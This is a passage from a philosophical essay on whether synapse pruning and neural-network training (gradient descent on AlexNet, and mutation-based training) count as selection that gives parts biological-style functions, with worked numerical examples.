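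The measure also doesn't settle which items belong in the group. A reviewer pointed out to Garson that whole regions of the brain would score very low. One part of the hippocampus has about 250,000 cells of a certain type, and if each contacts 10,000 others, the linkage is roughly 0.08, well below that of the ten rocks. Garson answers that the relevant population is only the set of synapses competing for the same target. That is reasonable, but choosing the group by how strongly its members interact would also allow someone to pick out three touching rocks. Garson also considers treating populations as a matter of degree, so that the ten rocks have at most a very low degree of function. On that view, the three touching rocks would have a high degree of function.

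### Competing for something

Other critics gave simpler counterexamples to the linkage requirement. Brandon Conley observed that every rock in a rock tumbler sooner or later hits every other. Peter Schulte made the same point with rocks that smash together as they roll down a mountain. Garson has since conceded that requiring high linkage does not exclude these cases.

Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing the same things that improve its own. When two hungry mice race for a food pellet, the faster one eats and so deprives the slower one. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one doesn't compete with it, because the hard rock gains nothing and even wears down a little. Garson thinks Schulte's requirement is nearly right but still too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others while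 helping itself, yet isn't competing with them. His revised theory requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another through a shared resource, so that each member's use of it makes it easier or harder for the others to use.

This fits the synapses better than linkage did, because there are good candidates for the resource. In the mouse muscle, the surviving axon spread into the area the other had vacated, which suggests that axons compete for space. In the visual cortex, they may compete for a growth factor that the target cell supplies in small amounts. Garson's 2012 paper mentions two pieces of evidence for this. Adding extra growth factor prevents the separate bands for the two eyes from forming, as expected if there were enough for all the axons. Removing it makes the connections from both eyes decay.

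The revision excludes the rocks in the tumbler, since they do not use anything up, but it is less clear that it excludes the crystals. If crystals growing in the same water draw on the same dissolved minerals, each leaves less for the others, so they seem to meet the new definition.

Garson's definition of a population may also exclude too much. Pierrick Bourrat objected that biologists define populations in several ways and that Garson had simply chosen one. In an example from Richard Lewontin, two strains of bacteria grow in a test tube without affecting each other, and one strain divides faster. Lewontin counts this as natural selection, but on Garson's definition the two strains are not one population. Garson replies that functions should not depend on anyone's interests. Whether two things affect each other's survival is a fact about them, whereas someone has to decide where "the wolf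 population of Idaho" begins and ends. That is a good reason to prefer his definition, but the definition is hard to reconcile with his statement that his theory keeps every function the traditional theory assigns, since the faster strain does leave more copies because of how it differs.

### If selection comes in degrees

Selection can vary in strength as well as in linkage. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, discusses Matthewson's 2020 argument about this. Nostril hairs keep out airborne particles, so evolution has favored them, but only mildly. It has favored working chloride channels in cell membranes far more strongly, because people without them have cystic fibrosis. Selection therefore comes in degrees, but people usually think a thing either has a function or does not. Matthewson argued that a selected effects theorist must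 either find a biologically principled cutoff, which he thought impossible, or accept that functions come in degrees too.

Kingsbury replies that the one principled cutoff is zero, so any amount of selection for an effect makes it a function. Matthewson had dismissed this idea because it would create a vast number of functions. For example, if the sound of a heartbeat once contributed even slightly to an ancestor's fitness, making that sound would be a function of hearts, although it is the textbook example of a side effect. Kingsbury accepts that there may be many more functions than we notice, but says we can ignore the minor ones, just as we ignore most of the causes of any event. She also argues that her view still excludes familiar accidents. Holding up glasses is not a function of noses, because it never led people with noses to have more children than people without them. She concedes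 that such examples do not prove that zero is the right cutoff.

Her answer works for strength, because there is a real difference between some selection and none, but it would not work for the linkage test. If any linkage above zero were enough for a population, Neander's pile of rocks would qualify. Kingsbury can use a lower threshold because she also requires copying, which excludes the rocks however much they grind together.

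### How much of brain development is selection

Even if being retained over rivals gives a synapse a function, such retention may not be common. Jean-Pierre Changeux and Gerald Edelman thought it happened nearly everywhere. In Changeux's account, the young brain first grows an excess of connections, largely at random, and activity then preserves some and eliminates the rest. Edelman applied the idea to whole groups of neurons, each with 50 to 10,000 cells, that respond in different degrees to the same stimulus. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among such groups, and notes that Edelman defended the idea with evidence about synapses.

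On the other side, Dale Purves argued in the 1990s, as did Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, that activity mostly builds new connections where the brain needs them. Garson calls this neural construction. Its defenders pointed out that the number of synapses in the human brain rises from birth to puberty, whereas a process of elimination should make it fall. Changeux replied that growth and elimination take place in repeated rounds, so the total can rise even if every round ends with elimination. This reply is fair, but it makes the total number of synapses poor evidence for either side.

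Observations of single axons are more informative, and they support a mixture of selection and construction. In 1993 Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker examined kittens with one eye closed. Within a week the closed eye's axons in the cortex were shorter and had fewer branches than the open eye's, as expected under selection. But the open eye's axons had also grown longer and more branched than in a normal kitten, which looks like construction. Turney and Lichtman likewise found that the surviving axon had usually grown into the competing axon's space within a day. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, closing one eye increased the loss of spines but did not change the formation of new ones.

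Some synapses are lost without competition. *Muscarinic Receptors in Developmental Axonal Competition at the Neuromuscular Junction* mentions both competition and a non-competitive reduction in how many endings one nerve cell can support. Pruning alone is therefore not evidence of selection. Garson thinks that both kinds of loss occur and that nobody knows which is more common.

### Strengthening without competition

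The standard example of construction is Hebb's rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. Under this rule, when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them changes so that the first is more likely to make the second fire again. Garson argues that this process creates no new functions, because nothing is selected over anything else, and that at most it amplifies functions a connection already has.

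He explains the difference with four neurons. A connects to C, and B connects to D. A and C often fire together, so their connection grows stronger. B and D do not, so theirs grows weaker. One connection has done better than the other, but this isn't selection, because neither affected the other. It would have been selection if A and B had both connected to C, and the strengthening of one connection had caused the other to be lost.

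Garson has good reason to insist on this. Francis Crick complained in 1989 that almost anyone's theory of the brain could be called a theory of synaptic selection, since in every theory some connections grow and others shrink. Nearly all connections that depend on activity also tend to reinforce themselves, because use makes further use more likely. If that were enough for a function, the firing that spreads through the brain in an epileptic seizure might have one, like the leak in Boorse's hose.

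The verdict matters for gradient descent because it, too, only strengthens and weakens connections. But Hebb's rule strengthens a connection because two cells were active together, whatever the result, while gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the loss. A theorist like Wright, who asks only whether a thing is there because of what it does, could find that difference decisive. It is not enough for Garson. A weight that grows because it reduces errors must also outlast something, and its growth must affect whether its rivals last.

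A small change to a learning rule can supply the missing competition. Many computer models of the brain add a rule that holds the total strength of all the connections to a neuron constant, so when Hebbian learning strengthens one connection, the others must weaken. The connections then share a limited resource, the neuron's fixed total. On Garson's theory, a connection that drives the others out could gain a function by doing so.

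## An image classifier trained by gradient descent: one network and no rivals

AlexNet is a neural network that labels photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented it in 2012, and its success led many researchers to turn to large networks trained by gradient descent. Newer classifiers overtook it long ago, but its training was simple, and Butlin (2022) uses it in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* as an example of a trained system that performs a function. AlexNet had no competitor, unlike each of the two axons on one muscle fiber.

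AlexNet assigns each photograph a probability for each of 1,000 labels. During training, a program fed it photographs from a collection of about 1.2 million, compared its probabilities with the correct labels, and adjusted the network's roughly 60 million weights by gradient descent. If the network gave a photograph of a panda a 2 percent probability of being a panda, the adjustment would raise that figure slightly.

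According to Butlin, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet comes to correlate with pandas, and training tends to preserve the combinations of weights through which that pattern produces the label "panda." He compares this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and because eating the pellets is rewarding, that state comes to cause pecking. Dretske thought this kind of learning could give an inner state the function of indicating something. Butlin argues that AlexNet also meets Dretske's conditions, since the panda pattern came to cause the label partly because it correlates with pandas.

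### One weight, step by step

A network with a single weight shows what "preserve" could mean here. Suppose the input is always 1 and the correct output is 3. The output then equals the weight, w, and the loss is (w − 3)². The slope of the loss is 2 × (w − 3). If the weight starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the first steps are these:

| Weight | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 1.4 | −3.2 | 2.56 |
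| 1.72 | −2.56 | 1.64 |
| 1.976 | −2.05 | 1.05 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after twenty steps the weight is about 2.98.

Two versions of the weight never exist at the same time, and the program never tests a move in the other direction, to 0.6.

The program also doesn't check whether a step has reduced the loss. With a step size of 1.1, the weight would jump from 1 to 5.4, and the loss would rise from 4 to 5.76. The next step would take the weight to 0.12 and the loss to 8.29. Plain gradient descent keeps each new weight until the next step overwrites it. Engineers avoid the problem by choosing smaller steps, but the rule itself includes no test for rejecting a step that raises the loss.

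### Shea's case: learning stabilizes what a system does

Defenders of teleological theories of content generally tie functions to selection of some kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) does not require selection for every function. He agrees that Wright's formula counts too many things as functions, but he doubts that any single condition would exclude the right cases, so he lists the processes that can give rise to functions.

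On Shea's definition, an output is a stabilized function of a system if one of three things has systematically stabilized the system's production of it: the output contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, it contributed through learning to the system's disposition to produce it, or, if the system is an organism, it helped the organism persist. The learning condition doesn't mention copies or rivals. In Shea's example, a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile becomes a function of the child's behavior, regardless of what evolution favored.

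Shea chose these processes because in nature they tend to accompany robustness, the ability to reach the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. For example, someone reaching for a cup will usually get it even if the cup moves a little. Shea holds that explaining behavior by what a system represents works best where robustness and stabilization occur together. A task function, as he calls it, must therefore be robust and also either stabilized or deliberately designed.

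Shea applies his account of function to ALCOVE, a small artificial neural network from 1992 that classifies objects by features such as size and brightness. He supposes that someone trains it to sort objects into two boxes. He argues that sorting them correctly then becomes a task function, because training replaces configurations of weights that tend to produce incorrect sorting and stabilizes those that produce correct sorting. AlexNet is vastly larger, but its training also depended on whether its answers were right.

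Supervised learning fits the definition less neatly than clapping does. The child claps before getting the smile, but AlexNet could start to get better at classifying pandas before it had ever ranked "panda" first. It is hard to see how a correct answer could have stabilized anything before the network had given one. Shea's definition allows for this, since it also covers learning from outcomes close to the target and from the bad results of doing something else. An untrained network also gives "panda" a small probability, so training has a weak version of the right response to strengthen.

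Training AlexNet is a kind of feedback, even though the network is given the correct answers, because each adjustment to its weights depends on the probabilities it has just produced. If it already gives the correct label, "panda", a probability close to 1, its weights hardly move. The reader who learned from a book that Paris is the capital of France, by contrast, need not have made a guess. This difference matters because Shea does not count imitation without feedback as this kind of stabilization. AlexNet's feedback does, however, contain much more information than a smile or a food pellet.

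A more important limitation is that Shea assigns functions only to the outputs of whole systems. AlexNet can have the function of labeling photographs correctly, but it does not follow that a curve detector inside it has the function of detecting curves. Shea treats internal parts as representations instead. In ALCOVE, each unit in the middle layer responds to one object, and the output layer sorts the objects into categories. He concludes that the middle units represent those objects, because their correlation with the objects best explains how the network does its task. A curve detector could represent curves in the same way without having a stabilized function of its own.

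This may be all that a theory of representation needs. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use Shea's account to argue that the lack of an evolutionary history need not prevent language models from having representations. They add that researchers would still have to identify which parts of a model represent and show how those parts contribute to its successes and failures. But deciding whether a curve detector is for detecting curves, as a heart is for pumping, requires a theory that gives functions to parts.

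### Butlin's mapping from populations to networks

Butlin offers such a theory. He builds on Shea's idea of stabilization but applies it to features of a system, such as combinations of weights. On his account, the function of a stabilized feature is whatever activity or effect caused it to be stabilized. He supports this by setting out five elements that natural selection and learning share. Filled in for AlexNet, they look like this:

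| Element | Natural selection | AlexNet's training |
|---|---|---|
| An entity whose features persist or change | A population and its traits | The network and its combinations of weights |
| An environment | The population's surroundings | The photographs, their labels and the program that compares answers |
| Inputs | The conditions that each generation faces | A photograph |
| Outputs | What the organisms do because of their traits | Probabilities for the 1,000 labels |
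| Feedback | How many offspring the organisms have | The difference between those probabilities and the correct label |

In this mapping, AlexNet corresponds to a whole population, not one organism. This avoids the question of which other networks AlexNet competed with. Butlin can say that the rivals, if there are any, are features within the network, just as short and long beaks are features within a population of finches.

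However, the five elements leave out how the features change. Long beaks become more common because finches that have them leave more offspring than other finches do, whereas a weight changes because a program adjusts it. Both processes involve feedback, but the mapping is too general to capture this difference. Since Buller and Garson both think that the comparison with rivals matters, the mapping gives them no reason to accept functions in AlexNet. Butlin does not need it to, because he argues that learning, as well as selection, can be a source of functions. He admits that the analogy between the two is imperfect.

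AlexNet also meets only loosely Butlin's requirement that outputs affect the environment. Its labels do not change the photographs or determine which one comes next. They affect only the program that calculates the loss. That would be an odd reason to deny that AlexNet has functions, since a student's exam answers also have their main effect through the person who marks them.

Butlin gives two further reasons for counting learning as a source of functions. First, learning, like natural selection, can build complex adaptations step by step and enables systems to reach outcomes robustly. Second, every real learning process is a product of evolution or design, so it already has a function. The second reason is weaker than it looks. If the parts of AlexNet get their functions from the training procedure's function, then they have what Millikan calls derived proper functions, and learning is not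 an independent source of functions.

(Butlin thinks that having functions is not enough for having goals, and that AlexNet has none.)

### Training as artificial selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make the stronger claim that training is "a form of artificial selection." They argue that weight configurations that reduce error are more likely to be retained, just as traits that increase fitness are more likely to persist. They conclude that a configuration's role in lowering the loss determines its function, as a trait's role in survival and reproduction does in evolution. They are writing about language models, but their argument concerns gradient descent and would apply equally to AlexNet.

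Artificial selection usually means something like dog breeding, where the breeder chooses among existing puppies and the others leave no descendants. Training AlexNet involved no such choice among existing networks. It is also unclear what "retained" means for a weight that keeps changing. In the one-weight example, 1.72 is better than 1.4, yet the program replaces it one step later, just as it replaced 1.4. An exact value lasts only once the weight has almost stopped changing. Something less specific does last, such as the weight's tendency to push the output up, which grows stronger as the numbers change.

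Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that changes to the weights, unlike mutations, are not random. They reply that this makes no difference, because in both cases an optimization process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This may be a good reason to attribute functions to trained networks, but it relies on optimization rather than selection. A theorist who requires selection could therefore accept it and still say that AlexNet has no functions.

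### The missing candidates

The main objection to calling gradient descent a form of selection is that it has no pool of candidates, rejects nothing and involves no competition. Breeding, evolution and the elimination of synapses all start with several items and end with fewer kinds, whereas AlexNet's training altered a single network.

Buller's strong theory requires real variants, and the steps that the weights could take but don't are not real variants, because they never happen. A defender of training as selection therefore cannot satisfy the theory by describing each update as a choice of the steepest way down from all the possible small steps.

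Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, replies that selecting requires more than one option, but not more than one object. A diner can select a dish from one copy of the menu, and a listener can select a frequency on one radio. This is a fair point about the word "select", but the theorists who require selection meant a narrower process, and it remains open whether selection in this broad sense can give anything a function.

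*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* finds the candidates inside the network instead.

This 2025 paper describes training as a process in which the random starting weights supply abundant variation, and gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error and diminishes the others. These patterns exist together and are exposed to the same photographs, but some can grow while others shrink without either affecting the other, as with Garson's two separate pairs of neurons under Hebb's rule. Many weights also end up at values that no weight had at the start. Showing competition would require evidence that the growth of one part of a network made another part shrink.

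Engineers often train several versions of a network and keep the best one. This is selection among networks in the ordinary sense, but it explains little about the parts of the network they keep. If all the versions learned to detect curves, the chosen one has a curve detector because of its own training, not because engineers chose it over the others.

### Admitting readers and teaching them

Richard Lewontin drew a distinction in 1983 that makes the objection more precise. A group can change because each of its members changes, or because some kinds of members become more common. The stars as a group change in the first way, since each star ages. In Darwin's theory, species change in the second way. Beaks can become longer across a species of finch without any bird's beak growing longer during its life, if finches with longer beaks leave more offspring. AlexNet changed in the first way,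 because training adjusted the weights of a single network.

Elliott Sober illustrated a similar contrast in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. Suppose every child in a classroom can read at the third-grade level. One explanation is that the school admits only children who can. Another is that each child learned to read at that level. The admission rule explains why the room contains only readers, but not why Sam, one of the children, can read. Sam's own history explains that. Sober concluded that natural selection explains how common a trait is in a population, not why a particular organism has it.

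AlexNet is like Sam. It can recognize pandas because training changed it, not because someone kept it and rejected networks that couldn't. If functions require selection, this counts against attributing functions to AlexNet.

Yet Sober's distinction also helps the other side, because it suggests that learning explains an individual's traits more directly than selection does. Philosophers wanted functions to explain why a thing is there by citing what it does. If Sober is right, natural selection can explain why stripes are common among zebras, but not why one particular zebra has them. AlexNet's training does explain why this particular network responds to pandas as it does, and it does so through the effects of its weights on its answers.

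Karen Neander rejected Sober's conclusion in two 1995 papers. She argued that he had considered only a single round of selection, which works like a sieve, and had overlooked cumulative selection, in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Her example is a lottery in which a ticket must match seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Guessing all seven afresh each time would take about 22 billion attempts on average. If each correct number stays fixed once found, the average is no more than about 210 by Arthur's formula. Cumulative selection therefore helps explain how a complex trait comes to exist, and so why an individual has it.

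The dispute continued after her papers. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, argues that the case for Sober's conclusion depends on a mistaken test of whether one fact helps explain another. Birch also points out that this case would, oddly, make what selection can explain depend on the metaphysical question of whether an individual's origins are essential to it.

If Neander is right, the fact that AlexNet's training built something new does not by itself rule out selection, because evolution builds new things too. But each round of evolution that contributes to the result involves some organisms doing better than others. AlexNet's training was also cumulative, but it had no such rounds.

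Arthur's theory does not require rivals. He adapts the lottery so that there is only one ticket, whose wrong numbers change at random while its right numbers stay. On his account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. The single ticket meets these conditions, and he argues that gradient descent does too. The random choice of training examples supplies variation, large errors produce large changes, and the small step size keeps each state close to the last. He grants that the changes are not completely random. His conditions exclude sieves, and therefore the rocks on the beach, because a sieve generates no new variation.

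The single ticket still differs from a weight in one way that matters for functions. Each number on the ticket appears by chance and is then kept or discarded depending on whether it matches, whereas gradient descent can produce a useful influence that has never been tried. Suppose the weight in the earlier example starts at −1, pushing the output down, and then moves to −0.2 and 0.44. At 0.44 it pushes the output up, which no earlier value did. Past effects of pushing the output up therefore cannot explain why the weight began to do so. It began because the program calculated from the slope that raising the weight would help.

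Once the upward push exists, training strengthens and maintains it, so its past effects can explain what happens next. That may be enough for a theorist who, like Godfrey-Smith, ties functions to what has recently kept a trait in place. But the most natural historical explanation of a part of AlexNet then covers why training kept it and not why it first appeared.

### Weights that last without doing anything

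A part's presence after training does not explain why training kept it. AlexNet's units replace any negative total with zero. Suppose one unit receives a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight of 1 and subtracts 5. Its total is never above −4, so its output is always zero. Raising the weight to 1.01 does not change the output, so the slope for that weight is zero. The slopes for the weights leading out of the unit are also zero, because those weights always multiply zero.

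Plain gradient descent therefore leaves this unit exactly as it is. It may last through the whole of training while useful weights change thousands of times, and yet it does nothing. (AlexNet's actual training also included weight decay, which would slowly shrink such a unit's weights. And if the earlier layers began to send it larger numbers, it could become active.)

This is a problem for any argument that infers that a feature has a function because training preserved it. It is especially a problem for using Arthur's theory as a theory of function, which he does not do. He measures persistence by how long a feature takes to change by a set amount, and he calls a feature value an adaptation if it makes a state last longer. The silent unit's weights last as long as any feature can. Engineers also often lower the step size late in training, which makes every weight last longer, regardless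 of what the weight contributes.

The silent unit doesn't meet Shea and Butlin's requirement that a feature persist because of its effects, since it has none. But a useful weight that has reached its best value has a slope of zero, just as a silent one does, so at that moment it is hard to tell which of them persists because of its effects.

A small disturbance would distinguish them. If someone moved the weight in the one-weight example from 3 to 2.5, the next two steps would take it to 2.6 and then 2.68, back toward 3. If someone moved the silent unit's weight from 1 to 1.2, it would stay at 1.2. Training holds only the first weight in place, and does so because of that weight's effect on the output. The test would be less conclusive in a network as large as AlexNet, since other weights might adjust to make up for the change, but it would still be better evidence of a function than the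 weight's persistence alone.

### What the theories imply for AlexNet

Shea says that training gives a network like ALCOVE task functions. By the same reasoning, AlexNet has the function of labeling photographs correctly. Butlin says that AlexNet performs the function of classifying images, and his account also gives functions to the features inside it that training stabilized. Goldstein and Levinstein attribute functions to the weight configurations of language models, for reasons that also apply to AlexNet. Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection but draws no conclusion about functions.

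If Butlin is right, AlexNet meets the conditions for functions in Dretske's 1988 book. According to Butlin, though, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske mentions networks that learn in the 1988 book. Dretske's 1993 remark was about intelligence, and it gives no reason to think that his conditions for functions exclude AlexNet.

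For the other theories, we have to work out the answer from their conditions. AlexNet's parts easily count as having functions under Wright's original formula. The connections that lead to the label "panda" are there because they raise the probability of the right answer, and raising it is a consequence of their being there. It is less certain that the parts have functions under his amended version, since correct labels benefit AlexNet's users more obviously than AlexNet itself.

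Whether training counts as selection under the theories that require copying is less clear than it first appears. Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* gives three necessary conditions for copying, and successive weights meet all of them. The weight of 1.4 resembles the earlier weight of 1 and exists because of it. The resemblance also depends on the earlier value, since the next weight would have been 2.2 if the earlier one had been 2.

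Even if each value counts as a descendant of the previous one, every value has exactly one descendant, whether its loss is high or low. No value reproduces more than another, so the process is not selection on Kingsbury's definition, and AlexNet has no functions on Buller's strong theory. His weak theory does not require selection, but a low loss does not give a set of weights more successors or make a successor more likely. The weak theory could apply only if lowering the loss could stand in for fitness. The same doubts about copying apply to Millikan's direct proper functions, but her derived proper functions could still apply if the training procedure has a function of its own.

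On Garson's theory, a thing can have a function without leaving descendants, but it must have had rivals. There was only one AlexNet, and it did not outlast another network, so a part of it would have a function only if that part had competed with other parts of the same network. Training by gradient descent does not show that it did.

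## Training by random mutation of the weights: the same path by another process

In living things, a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. But gradient descent calculates which changes to the weights will reduce the loss before it makes them. This seems to be another reason, besides AlexNet's lack of rivals, to deny that training is selection. However, engineers can also train a network by changing its weights at random and keeping the changes that reduce the loss, and several mathematical results connect this method with gradient descent. If both methods lead to the same network, it is harder to see why only one of them should give the network's parts functions.

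### Whether selection needs undirected variation

None of the theories of function discussed so far requires variation to be undirected. Buller's conditions for selection concern only how the variants fare, and Hull, Langman and Glenn do not restrict the source of variation either. Kingsbury's gardener chose each new hypothesis in light of her earlier results, yet Kingsbury offered her as the person whose learning comes closest to selection. Arthur requires random variation for cumulative selection, but not for functions.

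It would also be odd to require that the variation arise by chance. Suppose a breeder edits the genes of some wheat plants to make them resistant to a fungus. Over the next few years the fungus kills many of the other plants, and the resistant ones take over the field. The breeder directed the variation, but resistance spread because of its effect on survival, just as it would have if the same genetic change had appeared by chance.

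Direction also matters because it can explain a result without selection. If the breeder had edited every plant in the field, all of them would be resistant from the start, and the breeder's choice would be enough to explain this. Gradient descent resembles this case because it changes the only network there is. The objection from directed change therefore works mainly when there are no rivals, and a training method with rivals should avoid it even if something guides the variation.

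### One step, taken in two ways

With the loss (w − 3)² again and the weight at 1, a program that trains by mutation might create two mutants, with weights of 0.8 and 1.2. It runs both, finds losses of 4.84 and 3.24, and keeps the second. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 makes the same change. The slope at 1 is −4, so the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−4) = 1.2. Nobody could tell from the old and new weights which program had made the change.

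Random mutation produced a network with a weight of 0.8, which gave a worse answer and left no successor. Gradient descent never produced that network, and the slope only implied that it would have done worse.

The two histories differ under Buller's strong theory, because only the mutation history contains real variants in a common environment. The mutants also inherit most of their parent's weight, so a program that repeats the cycle meets Kingsbury's definition of selection. Garson could say that the mutants compete for a shared resource, since only one can be the parent in the next round. On all three theories, the surviving weight could have the function of pushing the output up.

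### Mutations that average out to gradient descent

The match between the two methods is not limited to a convenient choice of numbers. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a program that mutates one network over and over. At each step it adds a small random number to every weight and measures the new loss. If the loss has not risen, the program accepts the mutation. If the loss has risen, the program may still accept it, with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger:

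probability of accepting = e^(−β × rise in loss)

Otherwise it goes back to the old weights. The number β sets how strict the program is. This rule comes from physics, where researchers use it to simulate particles at a given temperature.

An example with a single weight shows why the result resembles gradient descent. Suppose the weight is 1, β is 1, and the mutation is equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. The program always accepts the upward mutation, because it lowers the loss. The downward mutation raises the loss from 4 to 4.0401, so the program accepts it about 96 percent of the time. Upward moves are therefore slightly more common, and the average move is about 0.0002 upward. On a steeper slope the program would reject more of the downward mutations, and the average move would be proportionally larger.

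Whitelam and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of weights as the mutations become very small. If the mutations have variance σ², the average change equals that of gradient descent with step size βσ²/2. If β is infinite, so that the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average change is still in the direction of steepest descent, but its size no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

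They tested the infinite case on two networks trained to reproduce a sine curve. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 mutation runs stayed close to gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. The agreement broke down when the mutations were too large.

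In a further test with β set to 1,000, Whitelam and colleagues found that the average of the runs resembled gradient descent, but individual runs did so very little. This matters because a function belongs to a part of an actual network, and no actual network followed the average path.

The silent unit from the discussion of AlexNet, whose output is always zero, shows how the two processes can have different histories but agree on average. Gradient descent never changes the unit's weights, but a mutating program changes them whenever it accepts a mutation that helped elsewhere in the network, so the weights drift. Over many runs these changes average to zero, as the equations predict. In any one run, though, a weight that began at 1 might end at 1.3 without ever having affected the network's output.

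Useful weights have a similar problem, because each mutation of the larger network changes all 7,489 numbers at once. A mutation that lowers the overall loss may include thousands of changes that did nothing or did slight harm. Those changes persist because they came along with useful ones, just as the heaviness of a polar bear's coat came along with its warmth. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, so it ties the change in a weight more closely to that weight's own effect. Mutation supplies the rivals that Buller wants, but in a single run it connects a part's persistence with what the part does less closely than gradient descent does.

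Whitelam and colleagues point out that their procedure does not need a population. It is still selection, because each mutant competes with its parent for a single place. A network with a low loss tends to keep its place longer and so produces more mutants, which is a kind of differential reproduction.

### Choosing the best of twenty mutants

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from a population genetics model in which each new mutation succeeds or fails on its own. Their program makes several mutants of a network, tests each separately, and moves to the best. They prove that as the number of mutants grows without limit and the mutations shrink toward zero, the best mutant approaches the network that gradient descent would have produced from the same batch of examples. The proof assumes that the loss changes smoothly and that its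 slope is not zero. The result holds because, with enough mutants in every direction, one will lie almost exactly along the steepest way down and so have the lowest loss.

No practical program comes near this limit. According to Kucharavy and colleagues, one can't realistically expect a random mutation to fall within 30 degrees of the gradient's direction in a network with more than 100 weights. Yet when they used only 20 mutants per step on a network with 9,854 parameters, it learned to recognize handwritten digits with over 60 percent accuracy in 800 steps, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

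Their explanation is that a large network can improve in many different directions. In an untrained network, about half of all random changes help, and the helpful ones are mostly at right angles to one another. The direction of gradient descent also varies a great deal with small batches. With four images per batch, the steps that different batches would produce were typically about 80 degrees apart.

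This experiment is good evidence that mutation and selection can train a network, but weak evidence that they follow the same path as gradient descent. With only 20 mutants, the program presumably reached a working network by a different path.

### Frank's law and the Price equation

Other researchers have argued from the opposite direction, by showing that the equations of evolution contain gradient descent. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a population's average for a trait into two parts. One part is due to some members leaving more copies than others, and the other to changes in the members themselves or differences between parents and offspring.

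Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from this a formula that he applies to natural selection and to most learning algorithms:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

Suppose half the networks in a population have a weight of 0.8 and half have a weight of 1.2, and those with the higher weight each leave three times as many copies. In the next generation three quarters of the networks have the higher weight, so the average weight rises from 1 to 1.1. Frank shows that this kind of change always equals the variance of the weight multiplied by the slope of relative fitness, which is the number of copies a network leaves divided by the average number. Here the variance is 0.04. Relative fitness rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the weight rises by 0.4, so the slope is 2.5, and 0.04 × 2.5 gives the 0.1 rise in the average. In Frank's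 formula, the slope is the force and the variance is the metric.

Frank takes the second part of the Price equation as the bias and adds a noise term to complete the law. To get from a population to a single network, he lets the members become more and more alike. The slope of fitness then becomes the ordinary gradient at one point, but the variance shrinks toward zero, so he replaces it with a metric from another source. In plain gradient descent, this metric is the step size the engineers choose.

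Replacing the variance with a step size is mathematically harmless, but it removes the variation that made the process selection, since a step size of 0.05 doesn't measure how much anything varied. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) also shows that selection moves a population's average along a kind of gradient, and that when the variance reaches zero, all the members are the same and there is no selection.

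Applying the Price equation directly to AlexNet leads to the same conclusion. The network is the whole population before and after each step, so no kind of network becomes more common and the first part of the equation is zero. All the change is in the second part. The two parts are a mathematical form of Lewontin's distinction between the two ways a group can change. Frank starts with an equation that separates these and ends with a formula in which gradient descent takes the place of selection.

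Frank describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts." It is useful for comparing algorithms, but it also covers Newton's method for finding the peak of a curve and Bayes' rule for revising probabilities. Few people would say that every use of Newton's method involves selection, and if fitting the law does not make Newton's method selection, it does not make gradient descent selection either.

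The comparison is less strained for algorithms that have populations. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) is about the formula that breeders use to predict how average traits respond to selection. The paper extends its results to the average of the candidates in an evolutionary algorithm, where a finite sample adds noise to each update.

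### Grimmer's noise condition

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's law classifies algorithms without determining which of them could describe a real evolving population. He looks for the conditions under which a run of gradient descent faithfully simulates such a population.

Grimmer imagines an asexual population in which each member's genotype is a list of numbers. Members with a lower loss have more offspring, and a member whose loss is 1 lower than another's has about 2.7 times as many. Offspring inherit their parent's numbers with small random mutations, which do not depend on what would be useful. Because the members never interbreed, Grimmer can divide the population into groups however he likes and follow one of them.

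Suppose the weights in one group form a bell curve around 1, with a variance of 0.05, and the loss is (w − 3)². The group's average moves by roughly the variance times the slope, or 0.05 × 4, to 1.2. (The exact figure, before mutation, is 1.18.) The approximate step is the same as before, with the group's average corresponding to the network's weight and the variance to the step size.

Mutation makes the group more varied in every generation, so the step size would keep growing. To prevent this, the simulation picks a narrower group from within the first at random and follows that one instead. The new group's average usually differs a little from the old one. This random shift is Grimmer's version of genetic drift, and its size depends on how much variance the simulation removed. The result is his noise condition:

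variance of the noise = variance of the mutations − change in the step size

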